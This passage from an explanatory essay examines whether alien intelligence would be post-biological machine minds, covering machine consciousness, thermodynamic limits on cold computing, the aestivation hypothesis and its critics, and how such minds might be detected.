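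Rees also allowed for coexistence in his symposium paper, where he imagined a signal from a complex machine whose organic makers might be long dead or might still live on their home planet. If the makers always survived as long as their machines, a randomly chosen population would have only an even chance of being post-biological, even if every civilization built designed minds. Humans might still be more likely to meet the machines, which travel more easily, but Davies could no longer say that biological intelligence is a passing phase.

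Davies also expects biological intelligence to be short-lived because, as he says in the SETI Institute collection, "emotion-bound" beings may destroy themselves in a nuclear war. This reason does not support the case for a handover, since a species that destroys itself before it builds designed minds leaves no successor.

### Intelligence without consciousness

The handover does not require designed minds to be conscious, that is, to have experiences. Davies' prediction is about intelligence, the ability to solve problems and pursue goals. In 2015 he said only that such minds would be far removed from human thinking and its "qualia", the felt qualities of experience. But a handover would lose more if the successors felt nothing, because experience could disappear from a civilization even as it grew more intelligent.

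Schneider regards machine consciousness as an open question. In humans, consciousness accompanies slow, deliberate thinking about unfamiliar things, so a superintelligence that had already mastered most tasks might have little use for it. She also doubts that a system without experience could be a self or a person. If she is right, such a system would lack an identity, as Davies expected, but for a more basic reason than the one he gave.

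It also matters whether consciousness can exist in a material other than ours. Jeremy Pober and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that it can in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (2026). They start by assuming that at least a thousand "behaviorally sophisticated" species arise over the lifetime of the observable universe, or one for every billion galaxies. Such species pursue complex goals, and they communicate and cooperate in complex ways.

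They then argue that these species would not all have the same chemistry. Life on Earth builds proteins from 20 amino acids, but chemists have counted about 10^54 possible sets and found thousands that might work as well as ours. Living things in clouds of sulphuric acid, like those on Venus, might make wide use of silicon, but life almost certainly could not use it instead of carbon for the backbone of its large molecules.

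The last step uses a version of the Copernican principle, the assumption that humans do not have a special place in the universe. If only two per cent of sophisticated species were conscious, humans would be strikingly lucky to be among them. Pober and Schwitzgebel therefore suppose that at least 20 per cent are, or 200 out of a thousand. It would be another strange coincidence if all 200 shared our chemistry, so consciousness probably occurs in different materials.

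Davies would question the first step, because he believes humans are probably the only intelligent beings in the observable universe. If he is right, there may not be a thousand species to reason about. The Copernican principle is also only a default assumption, and evidence that our chemistry is special would override it.

An older argument for the same conclusion imagines a surgeon who replaces a brain's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. The person would report no change, so the finished silicon brain would presumably be conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel think this argument fails because no chip could copy everything a neuron does. A neuron responds to blood flow, drifting chemicals such as nitric oxide, and slow changes inside the cell. They accept that humanlike consciousness may need something very like human neurons, though other kinds of consciousness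 may not. Someone who hopes to survive the handover as an upload might therefore leave behind a copy that has no experience, or a very different kind.

Schwitzgebel and Pober disagree about whether computer chips could support consciousness. Pober assumes that a material cannot support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think it can, and he sees no such reason for current chips. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept consciousness in other materials, we need a reason to exclude silicon. They agree that behaviour alone is poor evidence in many present cases. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, they deny the benefit of the doubt to systems designed to mimic the outward signs of consciousness, including a broad class of current AI. That objection would not apply to an alien machine that had never copied a conscious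 being's behaviour. The minds Davies imagined in 2015 would also have a stronger claim to consciousness than a chip, because their circuits would be made of living nerve cells.

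## Why such minds might stay silent or go unseen

Davies gives three reasons why post-biological minds might escape notice. They may not want contact, they may take no interest in the physical universe, and they may leave traces too faint to detect. Each could be true without the others. A mind that ignored humans might still surround its star with machinery that astronomers could see. A mind absorbed in its own thoughts would still need hardware and energy. A mind that left only faint traces could make itself easy to detect by building a transmitter.

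### Motives for silence

In Physics World, Davies writes that "we cannot know" what the priorities of such minds would be. This is a good reason not to count on the generosity that Sagan hoped for, but it doesn't justify expecting silence, because they might want to talk.

He went further in 2014, when he told the World Science Festival he couldn't believe a possibly post-biological civilization would have "the slightest interest in human beings". Asked about Stephen Hawking's warning that contact could be dangerous, Davies replied that aliens able to cross interstellar space could build robots and would not need human slaves. He added that if they had wanted the Earth, they could have taken it at any time in the past 4.5 billion years. These are good reasons not to fear an invasion, but they have little bearing on whether aliens would send a message. Davies also allowed that humans might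 be of "academic interest" to them, which could be enough for them to send a probe.

Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio offer a more general reason in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. Natural selection favours organisms that compete and spread. They argue that designed minds, which would not evolve by natural selection, "need not be aggressive or expansionist" and might spend a billion years in quiet contemplation.

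This shows that peaceful machines are possible, but not that they are likely. Selection could return if designed minds copied themselves with variations, as in Fernando's proposal, and it would favour the copies keenest to spread. A mind could check and correct its copies if it stayed in one place, but it could not keep them all the same across many light-years. Rees and Livio's argument therefore works best for minds that have already decided not to expand.

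### Small, cold and faint

Of the minds Davies describes, the hardest to detect run on quantum computers, which store information in quantum states that heat easily disturbs. The physicist Frank Wilczek calls such intelligence "quintelligence". Davies suggests that it might be small, need almost no energy, and sit in the cold of intergalactic space, where "we would never spot it". In a passage quoted by Reisz, he imagines such computers without "much interest in the physical Universe". A mind might lose that interest if it could create everything it wanted to think about, though it would still have to maintain its hardware.

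Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) reports that Wilczek explained in a 2018 newspaper article why a fast mind would be small. In a computer that takes ten billion steps a second, light travels just over an inch between steps. Parts much farther apart than that could not exchange up-to-date information. One reader of the site replied that a compact brain can have a large body. The limit applies to the part that thinks, not to any telescopes, mines or power stations that serve it.

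Cold helps a computer in two ways. It reduces the errors that heat causes, and it lowers the energy needed to erase information. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states become one, and the lost disorder has to go somewhere else, usually as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this costs at least

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 K, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. At 2.7 K, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, it is 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules, roughly 110 times less.

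A quantum computer can avoid most of this energy use because its basic operations are reversible, so it does not have to erase anything while computing. But *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) points out that even a reversible computer needs energy to clear new memory and correct errors, so its energy use could be very low but not zero.

A mind cannot easily be small, cold and powerful at once, because cold objects lose heat slowly. A sphere three centimetres across, held at 3 K in intergalactic space, could lose only about 4.5 billionths of a watt more than it absorbed. At Landauer's limit, it could erase about 150 trillion bits a second, far fewer than a large data centre on Earth. Such a mind could be powerful only if nearly all of its operations were reversible. Otherwise it would need to run warmer or have large radiators, and either would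 make it easier to see.

In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), Ćirković and Bradbury predict that advanced civilizations would move their computers away from the centre of the galaxy until matter became too scarce. Starlight is weaker farther out, so computers there can run colder and more efficiently. In the outermost regions, the computing a civilization gets from each joule rises with the square root of its distance from the centre, so it would have to move four times as far out to double its efficiency. Moving outward would also take it away from most supernovae.

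Ćirković and Bradbury compare these civilizations to compact city-states and say they would have little need to talk to beings with trillions of times less capacity for thought. These civilizations might even deliberately leave younger ones alone, hoping that one would stumble on a better computer design.

The gain from moving outward may be small. By Ćirković and Bradbury's figures, starlight near the Sun's orbit around the galaxy carries less than twice as much energy as the background radiation. A large black object there, far from any star, would settle at about 3.5 K. A computer at that temperature could erase only about a quarter more bits per joule if it moved to intergalactic space. A computer would gain far more by moving away from its star than by leaving the galaxy. Ćirković and Bradbury add that their limit might not apply to quantum computers, the kind Davies has in mind. They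 consider their most controversial assumption to be that every advanced civilization will maximize its computing efficiency.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and his co-authors suggest that we might see no aliens because civilizations are waiting for the universe to cool. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. The background radiation cools as the universe expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a minimum of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. A joule would then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it does now. A civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible might therefore gather materials early, shut down, and wait.

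The hypothesis proposed by Sandberg and colleagues requires civilizations that arose long before humanity and can spread over large volumes of space. These civilizations must also settle their internal disagreements, hold their territory against others, and sleep almost invisibly. They would have expanded before going quiet. Sandberg and colleagues accept that a civilization could sleep without expanding, but say this would not solve the Fermi paradox.

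Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, refute the reason for waiting. They reject the assumption that a civilization must release the disorder from its computers into the background radiation, though they do not dispute Landauer's principle. A civilization could instead put that disorder into matter that is not already as disordered as possible, and today's universe is full of such matter.

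A civilization with a hot object and a cold one can run an engine between them to power the erasure of bits, and the cold object can absorb the waste heat, until the two reach the same temperature. This process uses up negentropy, the amount by which matter falls short of maximum disorder. Erasing one bit of memory takes one bit of negentropy, however warm the background is. So until a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up the negentropy in it, it gains nothing by waiting.

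A mind that releases its heat into its surroundings would still do better in a cold place, so Davies' reason for putting quintelligence in intergalactic space still holds. But the reply makes silence harder to explain. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe gives civilizations an additional reason to seize as much matter as they can. They could build containers from even inert matter to trap some of today's radiation, then exploit the difference in temperature later. A mind that wanted to compute as much as possible would therefore be neither small nor quiet, which means Davies' silent minds must want something more modest.

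### A single exception

The main objection to explaining the silence by motives is that every civilization would have to stay quiet, since the Fermi paradox arises if even one would have expanded. A reader of Centauri Dreams extended this reasoning to individuals, arguing that if one member of a civilization sent out self-copying machines, the machines could fill the galaxy in about a million years.

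The strength of this objection depends on how many civilizations there are. Suppose each has a 95 per cent chance of staying quiet, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them stay quiet is then about 77 per cent for five civilizations, but less than one per cent for a hundred. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for Wilczek, who thinks there are plenty of older civilizations, than for Davies, who thinks there are probably none.

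In Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (2015), Rees writes that an alien might be a single integrated intelligence and not a society of individuals, in which case it would have no dissenters. Different civilizations could still make different choices. Physical reasons for silence are more likely to be universal than a taste for contemplation, because the laws of physics apply to every civilization. But Wilczek's limit and the advantage of cold explain only why a mind would keep its fast thinking in one small, cold place, and it could still send probes to other stars.

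In June 2026, Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, tried to explain why even an expanding civilization might be hard to see. He was partly answering Sergey Popov, who had argued that rational AI would reject expansion across the galaxy if the main motives were prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees that it would have no use for empires, but thinks some civilizations would still want backups of themselves around other stars. If p is the chance of a disaster that would destroy a civilization without backups, V is the value it places on survival, and c is the cost of the backups, they are worth making when

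pV > c

Sending a small probe across the galaxy would take very little energy by an advanced civilization's standards. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at one per cent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy and could make the crossing in about ten million years. Ivliev expects such probes to spend most of their time dormant and to limit their own copying, so astronomers might easily miss them.

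This explains how a civilization could expand without building anything that telescopes would notice from far away, but it answers only part of the objection. Ivliev thinks even quiet probes should have reached the solar system or its neighbourhood by now if any old civilization within range had sent them. He concludes that such civilizations probably never arose close enough to reach us, which supports Davies' view that humans are alone rather than the idea of silent minds. The evidence is still weak because searches for alien artefacts remain underdeveloped, as Ivliev himself says, and a small, inactive probe on the Moon or an asteroid could have gone unnoticed.

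### Curious machines

Designed minds might also want to communicate. In *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence*, Zuckerman (2026) considers a world where AI has taken over completely. He writes that if its makers had managed to make it conscious and curious, interest in interstellar communication "might well persist". This is as speculative as Davies' view that such minds would be indifferent to us. But it is at least as plausible, because makers who used AI for science would have a reason to make it curious.

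Such a mind could be very easy to detect. Zuckerman imagines a civilization that uses large space telescopes to find nearby planets with life, oceans and land. Based on his guesses, about 600 such planets would lie within 650 light-years. The civilization aims a separate 60-megawatt beam at each, powered by a solar collector only 200 metres on a side. It starts transmitting without waiting for a planet's first radio signals, so it avoids the delay that Davies raised as an objection to Sagan.

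The beams would be so strong that astronomers could have found one without looking for aliens. In one radio survey, the signal would appear about ten times as bright as the Crab Nebula, one of the brightest radio sources in the sky. None of the surveys that Zuckerman lists has reported a signal from a nearby, old, Sun-like star, though together they cover only part of the radio spectrum. This is some evidence against curious minds nearby but, as Zuckerman stresses, not against civilizations that are not trying to communicate.

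### What humans would detect

Even if most civilizations are post-biological, the one that humans detect may not be. If designed minds make up a share s of all civilizations, and each is v times as likely to be detected as a biological civilization, their share of detections is

sv / (sv + 1 − s)

Designed minds made up 99.1 per cent of civilizations in the most favourable case in the earlier table of lifetimes. The next table shows how their share of detections falls as they become harder to see.

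| Visibility compared with a biological civilization | Post-biological share of detections |
|---|---|
| Equal | 99.1% |
| One tenth | 91.7% |
| One hundredth | 52.4% |
| One thousandth | 9.9% |

If 99 per cent of civilizations are post-biological but designed minds are a thousandth as visible as biological ones, about nine detections in ten will be of biological civilizations. Davies' phrase "overwhelmingly likely" would then be badly wrong about encounters. Dick's estimate would survive the same correction, because if only one civilization in a million is biological, designed minds would still account for 99.9 per cent of detections. But if humans could never spot quintelligence, as Davies says, it would account for no detections, however common it was.

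Designed minds would probably differ from one another. Suppose that 999 in every thousand are invisible and one is as visible as a biological civilization. Their share of detections would again be 9.9 per cent. If that one built equally visible machinery around a thousand stars, designed minds would make up about 99 per cent of what astronomers found. Such expansion would undermine Davies' explanation for the silence but support his prediction that any alien intelligence we encounter will very probably be post-biological. It might also mislead humans about what most designed minds are like. Rees warns in Nautilus that we may only ever recognize "a small and atypical fraction" of the intelligence that exists.

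### Searching for anything odd

Davies thinks scientists are more likely to stumble on an unintended trace of technology than to receive a message. He told Cooper scientists should look for anything "fishy" in every field from molecular biology to radio astronomy. Since governments won't pay for such a search, he wants scientists to add it to their existing work and not discard odd results as bad data.

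Some of his examples are close to home:

- Biologists already sequence genomes, so they could scan them for an alien message at almost no cost. Davies told Reisz he would be "truly staggered" if they found one.
- Geologists could look for the remains of ancient mines, or for radioactive isotopes from nuclear engineering.
- Astronomers could look for a probe at the two stable points where an object keeps pace with the Earth as it orbits the Sun.

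The absence of something scientists expect to find could also be a clue to alien activity. Many physicists expect that the Big Bang made large numbers of magnetic monopoles, particles with only a north or a south pole, but nobody has found one. Davies suggests that aliens might have used up the local supply as fuel. He calls this "highly fanciful" and offers it only as an example of the kind of anomaly he means.

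A search for anything odd will produce false alarms. If astronomers examined a million natural objects, and each had one chance in 100,000 of looking artificial, they would have about ten false leads to rule out. In 2014 Davies compared the process to the discovery of the Higgs boson, which physicists first saw as a doubtful bump in their data, and said that confirming alien technology would take much longer.

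This kind of search could find a mine that visitors dug a hundred million years ago, or machinery that used a lot of energy around a nearby star. It would almost certainly miss quintelligence, because a quantum mind in intergalactic space would leave no mark on rocks or genomes and its waste heat would be extremely faint. Even if it erased 10³⁰ bits a second at 2.7 K, it would need to give off only about 26 megawatts. That is less than half the power of one of Zuckerman's beams, and the heat would spread in every direction at almost the same temperature as the background.

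The biological makers of such a mind might be easier to find than the mind itself. Centauri Dreams points out that biological societies would probably leave detectable traces before they became so inconspicuous. Astronomers who found those traces would have discovered a biological civilization but might never learn that it had a successor.
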